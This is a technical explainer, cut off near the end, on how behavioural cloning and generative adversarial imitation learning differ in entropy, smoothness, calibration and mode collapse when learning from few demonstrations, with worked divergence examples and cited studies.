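# Behavioural cloning and adversarial imitation learning from few demonstrations: overconfidence, smoothness and failure

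## The two methods and what a small demonstration set leaves open

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. Engineers use it for robots, vehicles and simulated characters, where showing the right behaviour is often easier than specifying it as rules or a score. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) divides the methods that learn from recorded situations and actions into two groups. Behavioural cloning (BC) fits a model that predicts the expert's action in each recorded situation. Adversarial imitation learning lets the model act in the environment and adjusts it until a classifier can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. The best-known adversarial method is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in a 2016 paper of the same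 name.

Careful definitions are needed to test the common view that BC produces overconfident behaviour and GAIL produces smooth behaviour when the expert supplies only a few recordings. This view treats several properties as one, though they can occur separately.

### States, actions and policies

For a car that has to keep to its lane, the *state* at each time step consists of the car's distance from the lane centre, its heading, its speed and the bend of the road ahead. The *action* is a steering angle or, in a simplified version, one of three choices: left, straight or right. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. It is usually probabilistic, and π(a | s) is the probability it gives to action a in state s. The probabilities it gives to all possible actions in one state make up its *action distribution*.

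*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the two usual ways for a neural network to represent this distribution. For a short list of actions, the network outputs one number per action, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to one. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, the network outputs the mean of a bell curve, and the width is either another output or a constant the designer picks. If the width is constant, the policy is equally spread out in every state, whatever the recordings contain.

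When the policy runs, each action leads to a new state, and the resulting sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*. To score a trajectory, researchers attach a *reward* to each step, such as one point if the car is in its lane. The *return* is the sum of these rewards, often with later ones discounted by a factor γ slightly below one. Suppose the expert stays in lane for all 1,000 steps of a drive and the learned policy leaves the road after 600. The *imitation gap*, the expert's expected return minus the learned policy's, is then 400 points. Researchers use this reward only to evaluate policies, not to train them with BC or GAIL.

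### Behavioural cloning

BC pools the recordings into a list of M state-action pairs and looks for the policy that minimises

L(π) = −(1/M) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ),

the negative mean log-probability of the expert's actions. If the policy gave a probability of 0.9 to what the driver did, that pair contributes about 0.1 to the sum. A probability of 0.5 contributes 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 contributes 4.6.

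*Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) derives this loss from the likelihood of whole trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each next state. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The starting-state and environment terms do not depend on the policy, so they are constant and can be dropped, leaving only the log-probabilities of the actions. BC can therefore be trained without knowing how a car responds to its steering wheel, and its loss does not connect an action to the state it leads to.

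In a problem small enough to write down as a table, the best policy under this loss comes from counting. Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) show in *Rethinking ValueDice* that this policy gives each action in a recorded state the frequency with which the expert took it, and gives all actions equal probability in every other state. (The loss doesn't constrain those other states, so the equal split is a convention.) If the recordings contain a slight drift to the left ten times, and the driver steered right in seven cases and straight in three, the policy gives 0.7 to right and 0.3 to straight. If they contain it once, and the driver steered right, the policy gives right a probability of 1. A neural network uses the same weights for every state instead of a separate table entry for each, so its output in an unrecorded state may be very far from an equal split.

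For continuous actions, many implementations replace the log-probability with the squared distance between the predicted and the recorded action. This is equivalent to using the log-probability under a bell curve of fixed width, so the network learns a single action for each state but not how much the actions vary. Li and colleagues used a deterministic BC policy after observing that learning the spread through shared network layers hurt BC's performance. A cloned policy can only be meaningfully described as overconfident if it has learned a distribution over actions.

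Implementations of BC also differ in how hard they push the policy towards certainty. Ho and Ermon held back 30% of the pairs and stopped training when the error on those pairs stopped falling. *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026), a benchmark built around a robot that plays the tabletop game Klask, added a bonus for spread-out action distributions and a penalty on large network weights.

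### Generative adversarial imitation learning

GAIL compares behaviours through their *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure records how often it visits each state-action pair when it runs in the environment, with later visits counting for less:

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π).

A good driver's occupancy measure is concentrated near the lane centre and has very little weight at the road's edge. Each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, and dividing ρ(s, a) by its total over all actions in state s gives that policy's action probabilities. A learner that matched the expert's occupancy measure exactly would therefore have the expert's policy. Ho and Ermon point out that exact matching is not useful with a finite set of recordings, because in a large environment almost every state-action pair would have an estimated occupancy of exactly zero. The learner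 would then have to avoid every pair missing from the recordings.

GAIL therefore makes a softer comparison by means of a classifier, the *discriminator* D. Here D(s, a) is the probability that a pair came from the expert (the 2016 paper uses the opposite sign). *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) writes the objective in this convention. The discriminator maximises, and the policy minimises,

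E[log D(s, a)] over expert pairs + E[log(1 − D(s, a))] over the policy's pairs.

For an ideal discriminator this quantity is, up to constants, a measure of distance between the two occupancy measures called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Training starts from randomly initialised networks and repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its trajectories.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that D rises on the expert's pairs and falls on the policy's.
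3. Give each of the policy's pairs the reward −log(1 − D). A pair with D = 0.1 earns about 0.1, one with D = 0.5 earns 0.7, and one with D = 0.9 earns 2.3.
4. Use reinforcement learning to make actions more probable if high total reward followed them. Ho and Ermon used an algorithm called TRPO, which limits how far the policy may move in one step.

An untrained policy weaves across the road, and the discriminator soon gives low values to state-action pairs near the edge. Step 4 adds up reward over the rest of the trajectory, so a turn of the wheel gets credit for bringing the car back to the centre several seconds later, whereas BC's loss does not include an action's later effects.

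The learned reward changes as the policy improves. The optimal discriminator depends on the ratio of the expert's occupancy to the current policy's, and it outputs one half everywhere once the two are equal. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* therefore warns against treating the learned reward as the one the expert was pursuing.

GAIL's objective can also include a bonus for spread-out action distributions, weighted by λ. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on every task except a simulated reaching arm. If GAIL policies in those experiments spread their probability more widely than cloned ones, the bonus could explain the difference only on the reaching task.

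### The methods use different information

BC and GAIL start from the same recordings, but GAIL also uses a great many trials in the environment, whereas BC uses none. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Ho and Ermon's smallest expert dataset held about 200 state-action pairs. Training GAIL on this task took 500 rounds of 50,000 pairs each, or 25 million pairs from the learner's own attempts. A simulated humanoid took 75 million, and balancing a pole on a cart took 1.5 million. Li and colleagues give a lower typical figure for simulated walking and running tasks, around 3 million interactions, which is still far more than most people would attempt with a real car.

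Each round also needs new trajectories, because step 2 uses samples of what the current policy does. Ho and Ermon describe the total as comparable to what reinforcement learning needed to train their experts from the true reward.

These trials seem to give GAIL whatever advantage it has in states missing from the recordings. Li and colleagues studied adversarial methods that have no access to the environment. For small finite problems with one expert trajectory, they proved that matching occupancy measures has a unique best solution, which is BC's, when distance is measured as the sum of absolute differences. They only conjecture that the same holds for other adversarial methods.

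In both methods, the expert's recordings are complete before training begins. GAIL's trials show the learner where actions lead, but they add no expert advice. GAIL's only evidence of what the expert prefers is the same small set of pairs, from which the discriminator has to generalise. Another family of methods goes back to the expert during training. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describes one of these, DAgger, in which the learner acts and the expert then labels the states it reached.

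### How much data is "few"?

Papers usually count demonstrations in trajectories, but the number of state-action pairs in a trajectory varies. Episodes in the standard simulated locomotion tasks run for up to 1,000 steps, yet the trajectories in the 2016 GAIL experiments held only about 50 pairs each because Ho and Ermon subsampled them. Four such trajectories contain about 200 pairs, a fifth as many as one full 1,000-step episode.

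*Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the thinning procedure, which picks a random starting point among the first u steps and then keeps one step in every u. With u = 20, a drive of 1,000 steps shrinks to 50. The practice remains common. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) includes a test that keeps one step in ten.

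Thinning the demonstrations hurts BC much more than it hurts adversarial methods. Suppose the car always starts in the same place and responds identically to identical steering. A clone that has learned every action in one complete recording will then retrace the recorded drive and never reach an unfamiliar state. Deleting 19 of every 20 steps leaves gaps along the route itself. Li and colleagues identify this as a reason for BC's poor results in the earlier comparisons, and note that thinning makes little difference to adversarial methods. That is plausible because the discriminator needs to learn where the driver spends time, and every twentieth step still gives a fair picture of that. A comparison that reports the number of demonstrations but not whether they are complete therefore omits something that can decide the result.

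Sohm and colleagues' human recordings on a physical robot cover 27 minutes of play and contain 80,591 time steps in 111 episodes. They consider this about what one session on the robot can yield. Consecutive steps are a fiftieth of a second apart and mostly resemble each other, so the recordings provide much less evidence than 80,591 independent observations would.

A small dataset does not determine how much the expert's actions vary within a state. Continuous measurements almost never repeat exactly, so the recordings typically show one action per state, and a driver who steered two degrees to the right might as easily have steered one or three. The dataset also does not determine what the expert would do in states that never came up. The policy still produces an output in both cases, which depends heavily on the network, the regularisation and the length of training.

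### Entropy, smoothness and jerkiness

*Entropy* measures how widely a policy spreads probability over the actions in one state. Its formula is H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), summed over the actions. With three steering choices, equal probabilities give an entropy of 1.10. A split of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 gives 0.39, and putting all the probability on one choice gives 0.

*Smoothness* describes how much a policy's action distribution changes between neighbouring states. In a smooth policy, moving the car a centimetre to the left would change the distribution very little.

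Jerkiness is how abruptly the executed action changes from one moment to the next. Three simple lane-keeping policies show that none of these properties determines the others.

| Policy | Entropy | Smoothness | Ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks left, straight or right at random, everywhere | Highest possible | Perfectly smooth | Jerky |
| Steers back in proportion to the distance from the centre | Zero | Smooth | Gentle |
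| Steers fully left when right of centre, fully right when left of it | Zero | Jumps at the centre line | Jerky |

A discriminator can also be smooth, meaning that its output changes little when the state or action changes slightly. A policy trained against a smooth discriminator can still be extreme, as the Klask robot shows. When Sohm and colleagues varied the distance between the player's peg and the ball and held everything else fixed, their GAIL discriminator's output stayed between 0.50 and 0.52, so it was nearly flat in that direction. The policy trained against it commanded the maximum permitted speed, 1.0 metres per second, on 99.65% of steps. The cloned policy exceeded the expert's limit of 0.2 metres per second on only 4.1% of steps and never went above 0.331 metres per second.

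The set-up gave GAIL a speed range five times the expert's, and Sohm and colleagues caution that the discriminator may have told the two apart by speed alone, so this is weak evidence about GAIL in general. The 99.65% figure also doesn't establish which of the three properties is at fault. Samples from a very wide bell curve, clipped to the permitted range, fall on the limits nearly all the time, but so do samples from a narrow curve centred beyond them. The motion at those limits can be steady or violent, depending on whether the policy holds full speed in one direction or alternates between directions.

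### Overconfidence and calibration

A policy is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the expert takes each action. For example, in the states where a calibrated policy gives "right" a probability of 0.8, the expert steers right about 80% of the time. Checking calibration requires expert data held out from training, because a policy that has memorised its training pairs will look perfectly calibrated on them.

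*Overconfidence* means giving an action more probability than the demonstrations justify in a state they cover rarely or not at all. The counting policy that puts probability 1 on "right" after a single observation is overconfident in this sense, even if the driver would always steer right there. Calibration is averaged over the states checked, so a policy can be well calibrated on ordinary driving and still be highly overconfident on the hard shoulder.

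A policy can have low entropy without being overconfident. Li and colleagues concentrate on deterministic experts, which always take the same action in a given state, and they consider this the true situation in many applications. If the expert is deterministic, a policy that spreads its probability widely in well-covered states is badly calibrated. Finding that GAIL policies have higher entropy than cloned ones would therefore not by itself show that they are better calibrated.

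Li and colleagues note that executing the mean action at test time is important for good results, even when the policy has learned a distribution. The width of that distribution then has no effect on the return, so the return is a poor substitute for measuring the policy's probabilities.

### Covariate shift and compounding error

When a learned policy drives a car, each action helps determine the next state, so a mistake affects later inputs in a way that it does not in ordinary supervised learning. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, identify this feedback as the cause of *covariate shift*, the difference between the states in the demonstrations and the states that the learned policy reaches.

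Suppose a cloned driving policy steers slightly too far to the right, and the car ends up half a metre off centre. The expert was seldom there, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back, and the policy's next action is less reliable. The car may then drift further, into states with no examples at all. This growth of small errors over an episode is called *compounding error*. It requires a first mistake, so a clone of a complete recording can avoid it in a perfectly repeatable environment.

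The Klask robot shows the same pattern in a less repeatable setting. After a collision pushed the peg somewhere the human players had not been, the cloned policy could not recover and drifted to the wall. When Sohm and colleagues increased the demonstrations from 80,000 steps to 5 million, with a trained program instead of humans as the expert, BC steadily improved at predicting the expert's actions on unseen expert data. The share of variance explained rose from 0.44 to 0.67, but BC's deficit in play against the expert stayed flat. They read this as consistent with compounding error, though they have not isolated how much the opponent contributed.

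Covariate shift can occur without overconfidence. A policy that splits its probability equally among three steering actions in an unfamiliar state is suitably uncertain, but it will still choose wrongly two times out of three if only one of them is right. Overconfidence is harmful mainly when something else relies on the policy's probabilities. Gammelli and colleagues describe methods in which the robot requests help from the expert whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. If the policy remains certain when the car is on the hard shoulder, no request is sent.

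GAIL has some protection against compounding error because the policy learns from its own mistakes during training. The half-metre drift occurs many times during the trials, and the policy earns more reward when it recovers. But it practises in only one environment. Once training stops, the GAIL policy is as fixed as the cloned one, and an icy road can take it into states that were in neither the recordings nor the trials.

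## What the two objectives ask of the action distribution

With unlimited demonstrations and a policy flexible enough to represent any behaviour, BC and GAIL would learn the same action distributions, and neither would be more confident than the expert. They differ when the policy is too simple to represent the expert, when there are few demonstrations, or when training ends before reaching the best solution.

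### Unlimited data and a flexible policy

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a probability distribution q is from another distribution p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)].

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is zero when the distributions p and q are identical and positive otherwise, and the order of p and q matters. In imitation learning, the *forward* KL has the expert as p and the learner as q, and the *reverse* KL swaps them.

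Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, wrote the objectives of several imitation methods in this form. BC minimises the forward KL between action distributions, averaged over the states the expert visits:

E[KL(π_E(· | s) ‖ π(· | s))] over expert states = −E[log π(a | s)] over expert pairs − H(π_E).

The term with log π is BC's usual loss, and the expert's entropy H(π_E) does not depend on the learner. A policy reaches the minimum of zero only by matching the expert's probabilities in every state the expert visits, which makes it perfectly calibrated in those states.

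GAIL minimises

JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) − λH(π), where JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) = KL(ρ_π ‖ m) + KL(ρ_E ‖ m).

Here m is the average of the two occupancy measures, each scaled to sum to one, and H(π) is the policy's average entropy over the states it visits. When λ = 0, the minimum is again zero, and the learner that reaches it has the expert's policy. Arenz and Neumann (2020) note in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* that every such divergence has the same best solution if the learner can match the expert exactly.

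A positive λ makes the policy more spread out than the expert, which worsens its calibration somewhat, depending on the size of λ. In a task with one state and two actions, where the expert always chooses the same action, setting the derivative of GAIL's objective to zero gives the other action a probability of about 1 / (1 + 2^(1/λ)). This is roughly one in a thousand for λ = 0.1 and effectively zero for λ = 0.001.

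### The part that BC leaves out

Because an occupancy measure multiplies state visits by action probabilities, the forward KL between two occupancy measures splits into a state part and an action part:

KL(ρ_E(s, a) ‖ ρ_π(s, a)) = KL(ρ_E(s) ‖ ρ_π(s)) + E[KL(π_E(· | s) ‖ π(· | s))] over expert states.

The action part, on the right, is BC's objective. BC omits the state part, which compares how often the two policies visit each state.

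Suppose that in the lane centre the expert steers slightly left and slightly right equally often. One clone steers left too often, and another steers right too often by the same amount. BC's loss in that state is the same for both. But if the road slopes down to the right, the slope returns the first clone's car to the centre and sends the second's towards the verge, and only the state part measures this difference.

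The omission is harmless if the clone is perfect, because a policy with exactly the expert's action distributions also visits the expert's states. For an imperfect clone, two results together bound the state part. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) shows that minimising the forward KL between whole trajectories is the same as minimising BC's loss, and that the divergence between trajectories is at least as large as the divergence between average state-action distributions. Over an episode of T steps, the state part can therefore be at most T − 1 times the action part. A clone that gives a deterministic expert's action 99.9% probability in every state has an action part of 0.001, but over 1,000 steps its state part could still be as large as 1, which is a substantial mismatch.

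Unlike BC, GAIL compares states, and it also uses a different divergence. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested these differences separately on benchmark tasks and attribute most of the gain in return to comparing states.

### When the policy cannot represent the expert

The choice of divergence starts to matter when no available policy matches the expert. Arenz and Neumann note that this is common, because many learned policies are Gaussian, meaning they use a single bell curve over the actions in each state.

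Suppose the expert passes an obstacle in the road on either side equally often. The steering commands cluster around −1 and +1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each, so the expert's distribution has two peaks, or *modes*. The task has one step, so the occupancy measure is the action distribution. The learner chooses the mean and width of a single bell curve.

The forward KL is smallest when the bell curve has the same mean and variance as the expert's actions, which are 0 and 0.1² + 1² = 1.01. About 38% of this clone's commands fall between −0.5 and +0.5, where the expert steers less than once in a million attempts, and many of them would hit the obstacle. The reverse KL is smallest for a narrow curve near +1 or −1, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so that policy always passes the obstacle on the same side.

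This happens because the formula is asymmetric. The forward KL averages over the expert's actions and becomes very large if the learner gives almost no probability to something the expert does. The learner therefore covers both modes and whatever lies between them (*mode covering*). The reverse KL averages over the learner's actions and becomes very large if the learner does something the expert almost never does. Ignoring half of the expert's behaviour raises the reverse KL by only log 2, or about 0.69, so the learner concentrates on one mode (*mode seeking*).

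BC is the broader policy here, contrary to the common claim. The BC curve has an entropy of 1.42, compared with −0.19 for the expert and −0.88 for the narrow curve. Entropies of continuous distributions can be negative, and only the differences matter. BC's breadth makes the clone badly calibrated, even in a state covered by unlimited data.

This result depends on the policy being a single bell curve. *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which studies learning from recorded data with rewards, also attributes the averaging to the combination of a single-peaked policy and the forward KL. A cloned policy made of two bell curves could reproduce both modes exactly. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) suggests that highly flexible policies, such as diffusion models, may weaken both mode covering and mode seeking, though the choice of divergence can still affect performance.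 If a designer keeps the single bell curve but fixes its width at 0.1, BC's best mean is still 0, so the clone steers straight at the obstacle nearly every time.

### The Jensen-Shannon divergence can go either way

GAIL doesn't minimise the reverse KL. (Another adversarial method, AIRL, does.) Its Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, and it can never exceed 2 log 2, or 1.39. These are the values for the two steering policies:

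| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide: mean 0, variance 1.01 | 1.6 | 18 | 0.80 |
| Narrow: mean +1, standard deviation 0.1 | 99 | 0.69 | 0.43 |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is lower for the narrow policy, so GAIL's objective ranks these two policies in the same order as the reverse KL. The two objectives can rank other pairs of policies differently.

Ke and colleagues tested a task with one state and three actions, a, b and c. The expert chooses a and b equally often and never chooses c. The learner can choose from only three policies, which are always a, always b, or a mixed policy that takes a and b with probability ε each and c the rest of the time. With ε = 0.28, the mixed policy takes c 44% of the time. Minimising either the forward KL or the Jensen-Shannon divergence led to the mixed policy, while minimising the reverse KL led to a policy that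 always takes a or always takes b.

The outcome for Jensen-Shannon depends on ε. The formula gives the mixed and single-action policies the same divergence at ε = 0.25, where the mixed policy takes c half the time. Below that value, the single-action policy has the lower divergence. Ke and colleagues' plot also places Jensen-Shannon between the two KL divergences, and they write that it can produce either kind of behaviour, depending on the environment, the demonstrations and the starting point of training.

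They found the same pattern in a grid of nine squares with an undesirable square in the middle. They enumerated every policy in the class and computed its divergence exactly. Minimizing the reverse KL gave one of the expert's routes, whereas minimizing the forward KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence gave a policy that interpolates between them. Training by gradient steps gave similar results in both tasks. The Jensen-Shannon version is GAIL without its entropy bonus.

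This is good evidence that GAIL does not always avoid averaging, but the policies were severely restricted. In the gradient experiments, a single number per state set the probabilities of all the actions. In the three-action task, a policy free to choose each probability separately would have given a and b a probability of one half each under any of the three divergences.

Other researchers describe the Jensen-Shannon divergence as mode seeking. Ghasemipour and colleagues class GAIL's objective as more mode seeking than BC's and suggest that this might help when demonstrations are scarce. Their experiments did not settle this, and they say that testing it would require experts with several modes. Judging by the steering and three-action examples, the disagreement seems to be partly about which alternatives the policy class offers.

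### Where GAIL's spread comes from when data are few

Ho and Ermon objected that a learner that exactly matched a finite set of recordings would never visit a state-action pair missing from them. In a state recorded once, the exactly matched policy would therefore give the recorded action a probability of 1, as a clone based on counting does. The GAIL objective does not account for the sample being small. If a trained GAIL policy spreads its probability more widely than the recordings do, the extra spread comes from the discriminator's limited capacity, the entropy bonus, the policy class or the cautious policy step.

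When actions are continuous, the discriminator must be limited. A Gaussian policy has zero probability of sampling a recorded steering angle exactly, so a discriminator with unlimited capacity could give D = 1 on the recorded pairs and D = 0 everywhere else, and the policy would earn no reward for any action it sampled. Arenz and Neumann note that in practice the discriminator is updated only slightly in each round, to avoid vanishing gradients. A network that cannot isolate single points has to give similar values to similar actions, and the policy can spread over those actions with little loss of reward.

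However, a weak discriminator does not guarantee a sensible spread. In the obstacle example, if the discriminator is a logistic classifier that receives only the steering command a, a policy that always steers at exactly 0 would leave it at D = 0.5 everywhere, because the expert's average command is also 0. If the classifier also receives a², the policy must match the expert's variance too, and the bell curve that BC fits, with mean 0 and variance 1.01, does so. Ho and Ermon similarly note that older methods with very simple reward functions can fail to imitate the expert, and they used a discriminator with two hidden layers of 100 units.

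The entropy bonus is the only part of GAIL's objective that directly rewards spread. Ho and Ermon used it only on the reaching arm, with λ = 0.001. With four expert trajectories, this improved performance slightly but significantly over λ = 0. That setting rewards spread only weakly, since halving the standard deviation of a Gaussian in one action dimension lowers the bonus by just 0.0007. Their test measured task performance, so it does not show how much the action distribution widened.

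The policy class limits how narrow a policy can get. A softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, and a bell curve always has some width. But Ho and Ermon used the same policy architecture for BC and GAIL, so this limit alone cannot explain a difference between the methods in their experiments.

The cautious policy step matters because the discriminator's reward depends on the current policy. Suppose the expert passes the obstacle equally often on each side, but the learner currently passes on the right 60% of the time and on the left 40%. The ideal discriminator gives D = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.56 on the left and 0.45 on the right. The rewards, −log(1 − D), are 0.81 for left and 0.61 for right. A learner that fully maximised this reward would always go left. The next round's reward would then favour the right, and the learner would switch to always going right. Small steps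 let the policy approach 50% on each side instead. Arenz and Neumann identify a general weakness of adversarial methods, which is that their rewards can quickly become invalid after a large policy update.

The example also shows a pressure towards narrow policies. While the discriminator is fixed and λ = 0, the policy step is ordinary reinforcement learning, and a policy that takes one best action in each state can always achieve the highest return. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to maximising expected return itself, and argues that penalties for leaving a more varied reference policy only oppose this pressure. In related work on language models, *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) shows that standard policy-gradient methods implicitly minimise a reverse KL to a target distribution in which probability grows exponentially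 with reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also on language models, predicts that if a model cannot represent the target and is penalised only slightly for leaving its starting distribution, training drives it towards a few valid outputs.

These results do not transfer directly to GAIL, because its reward changes during training. If the policy overuses an action, D falls for that action and the reward drops. This corrects the policy only if it still sometimes samples the action it underuses. Once the policy has stopped passing on the left, D may be close to 1 there, but no trajectory receives the reward.

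Implementations also differ in the reward. Ghasemipour and colleagues describe GAIL with the reward log D, which hardly distinguishes between actions the expert takes more often than the policy but strongly penalises those the policy takes much more often than the expert. If the policy takes an action ten times as often as the expert, log D is −2.4 and the alternative reward, −log(1 − D), is 0.1. If the expert takes it ten times as often as the policy, the values are −0.1 and 2.4. Both rewards rise with D, but they can change a partly trained policy in different ways.

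### Mode collapse in GAIL

*Mode collapse* is the loss of some of the expert's modes during adversarial training. Researchers first studied it in generative adversarial networks, the image generators on which Ho and Ermon modelled GAIL. Wang, Merel and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors*, looked for it in a simulated two-legged walker. They trained 60 expert policies to move at target speeds of −1, 0, 1 or 3 metres per second, which produced several peculiar styles of movement. They recorded 20 episodes of 400 steps from each policy, giving 1,200 demonstrations.

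Wang and colleagues judged from video that GAIL policies trained on these recordings were much less diverse than the experts and mixed different behaviours together instead of reproducing any of them coherently. They give no measure of diversity for GAIL. They describe the training set as relatively small and suspect that it covered the possible trajectories too thinly. They report GAIL's walker results for only this dataset, so the experiment does not show how the number of demonstrations affects mode collapse.

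Their remedy was to give the policy and the discriminator a code summarising a single demonstration, produced by a separate network trained with supervised learning. Once the code specifies a style such as a slow backward shuffle, the remaining distribution has roughly one mode, so minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence no longer forces the policy to choose between styles. The supervised model alone could imitate some of the walker's trajectories but performed poorly overall. Adding the adversarial stage made the walker more reliable and brought its speed closer to the demonstrations. The survey *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024) lists several other methods that supply such codes for the same reason.

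A more flexible policy does not necessarily prevent mode collapse. In *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning*, Lee, Choi and Oh (2018) tested learners on a task with four goals around a central area, where several directions are equally good. They trained the learners on 300 demonstrations, using seven random seeds. One version of GAIL had a mixture of Gaussians that could represent all the directions and an entropy bonus that rewarded keeping them, but it still lost some of the goals. Its return rose about as fast as the return of Lee and colleagues' own method, which reached all four, because a policy can get a high return by reaching any one goal repeatedly.

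Lee and colleagues blame the form of the entropy bonus. The usual entropy of a mixture has no exact formula, so they had to approximate it, and the approximation penalises overlap between the bell curves only indirectly. They propose Tsallis entropy instead, which has an exact formula that penalises overlap directly.

Mode collapse is distinct from low entropy in each state. A walker that has lost every style except running at 3 metres per second may still have a wide bell curve around each joint movement. A policy with a narrow distribution in every state can also reproduce several styles if it starts in different states or receives a code for the style. Wang and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against GAIL reproducing the full range of an expert's behaviour, but they do not show that its action distributions are narrow.

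### What the objectives do not determine

Neither objective has a term for smoothness. The KL and Jensen-Shannon divergences treat state-action pairs as separate labels, so both would stay the same if every state were renamed at random and similar states were no longer neighbours. If a trained policy responds smoothly to small changes in the car's position, that smoothness comes from the networks, their regularisation or the training procedure.

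The objectives also barely constrain confidence in states the expert never visits. BC's loss omits these states. GAIL's divergence counts the learner's visits to them, but the average m there contains only the learner's own behaviour, so the spread of actions within the state doesn't directly affect the divergence. The actions matter only through where they lead. On the hard shoulder, GAIL's objective therefore favours whichever action gets the car back to familiar road soonest. This may be the right action, but the objective pushes the policy to choose it confidently rather than express uncertainty.

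Both objectives average over states, so they can be small even when there are large errors in rare states. If a state accounts for one visit in a thousand and the KL divergence between the action distributions there is 5, it adds only 0.005 to BC's objective.

This analysis describes the best solution, which training may not find. GAIL's discriminator only estimates the divergence from samples. Ke and colleagues found that for the policies that looked best, these estimates were often much lower than the true values for the forward KL and Jensen-Shannon divergences. When they trained GAIL and a reverse-KL method on simulated robots, both got stuck at saddle points, where training stalls although the imitation is still poor. Training converged reliably only after they mixed the task's true reward into the learning signal with a weight of 0.2, and that reward isn't available to someone who has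 only demonstrations.

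## Why cloned policies become overconfident

With unlimited demonstrations and a flexible policy, BC would produce a perfectly calibrated clone, so its overconfidence must come from the conditions of real training. The four main causes are small sample counts, the way neural networks fit data, states missing from the demonstrations, and knowledge that the expert had but the learner lacks. More demonstrations of the same kind correct the small counts but don't supply the missing knowledge.

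### Small counts

Suppose that in a certain state the expert picks action A with probability 0.7 and action B with probability 0.3, and that the recordings contain two visits to that state. The expert picks A both times with probability 0.49 and B both times with probability 0.09, so 58% of the time the recordings contain only one of the two actions. BC that estimates probabilities by counting then gives that action a probability of 1, even when it is B, which the expert picks only 30% of the time. With five visits, the recordings still contain only one action 17% of the time, and with ten visits, 3% of the time.

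Counting finds the policy that makes the recordings most probable. Averaging over all the policies that could have produced the recordings, each weighted by its probability given the recordings, gives a less extreme estimate. If every value of the expert's probability of choosing A is equally plausible beforehand (a *uniform prior*), then k choices of A in n visits give an average of (k + 1) / (n + 2). Two choices of A in two visits give 0.75, compared with 1 from counting.

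The right probability depends on the prior. A prior that favours experts who nearly always repeat themselves, such as a Beta distribution with both parameters set to 0.1, gives 0.95 after the same two visits. If the expert is deterministic, which Li and colleagues consider common, the clone's probability of 1 is correct and 0.75 is underconfident. It is impossible to tell from two visits whether the expert is deterministic, so only knowledge from outside the recordings can justify certainty.

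### Network training

Continuous states almost never repeat, so a neural network has to pool evidence from similar states. If the driver steered right in seven of ten similar positions and went straight in the other three, a network that treats the positions alike gives "right" a probability of about 0.7. But BC's loss is lower if the network tells the ten positions apart and predicts each recorded action with certainty, and a large network can usually do that.

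Suppose the policy chooses between two actions, and let z be the network's raw output, or *logit*, for the recorded action minus its logit for the other. The softmax gives the recorded action a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and the loss is log(1 + e^(−z)). The loss is 0.13 at z = 2, 0.018 at z = 4 and 0.0003 at z = 8, where the probability is 0.9997. The loss never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing z for as long as it runs.

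Suppose the network also gives "right" this probability in new positions of the same kind, where the driver still steers right 70% of the time. Its top choice matches the driver's action 70% of the time, as often as a calibrated policy's. But its average loss there is about 2.4, compared with 0.61 for the calibrated policy. This kind of overconfidence therefore raises the loss on held-out data without changing the accuracy.

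A policy that outputs a bell curve has a similar problem. Apart from a constant, its loss on one pair is

log σ + (a − μ)² / (2σ²),

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. For any given error, the best σ is equal to the size of that error. If the network's mean passes through every recorded steering angle, the errors vanish, σ shrinks towards zero and the loss falls without limit. A driver whose steering varies by a degree may end up with a clone whose bell curve is a hundredth of a degree wide. Early stopping, penalties on large weights and a minimum value for σ all limit this.

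Training can also make a policy too broad. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, note that this happens because networks with a learned width sometimes treat real structure in the data as noise. They prevent it with a loss that fits the mean by squared error and then fits the width to the remaining error.

Recent evidence on this cause comes mainly from language models, whose first training stage is BC on human text. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reviews five studies from 2025. It reports that a low training loss does not predict how much a language model will gain from later reinforcement learning, and is sometimes accompanied by smaller gains because the model has become overconfident. All five studies concern models that choose the next word from a fixed list, so they do not show how large the effect is in a robot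 policy trained on a few trajectories.

### Unfamiliar states

Because BC's loss omits unrecorded states, the network simply extends to the hard shoulder whatever pattern it learned on the road.

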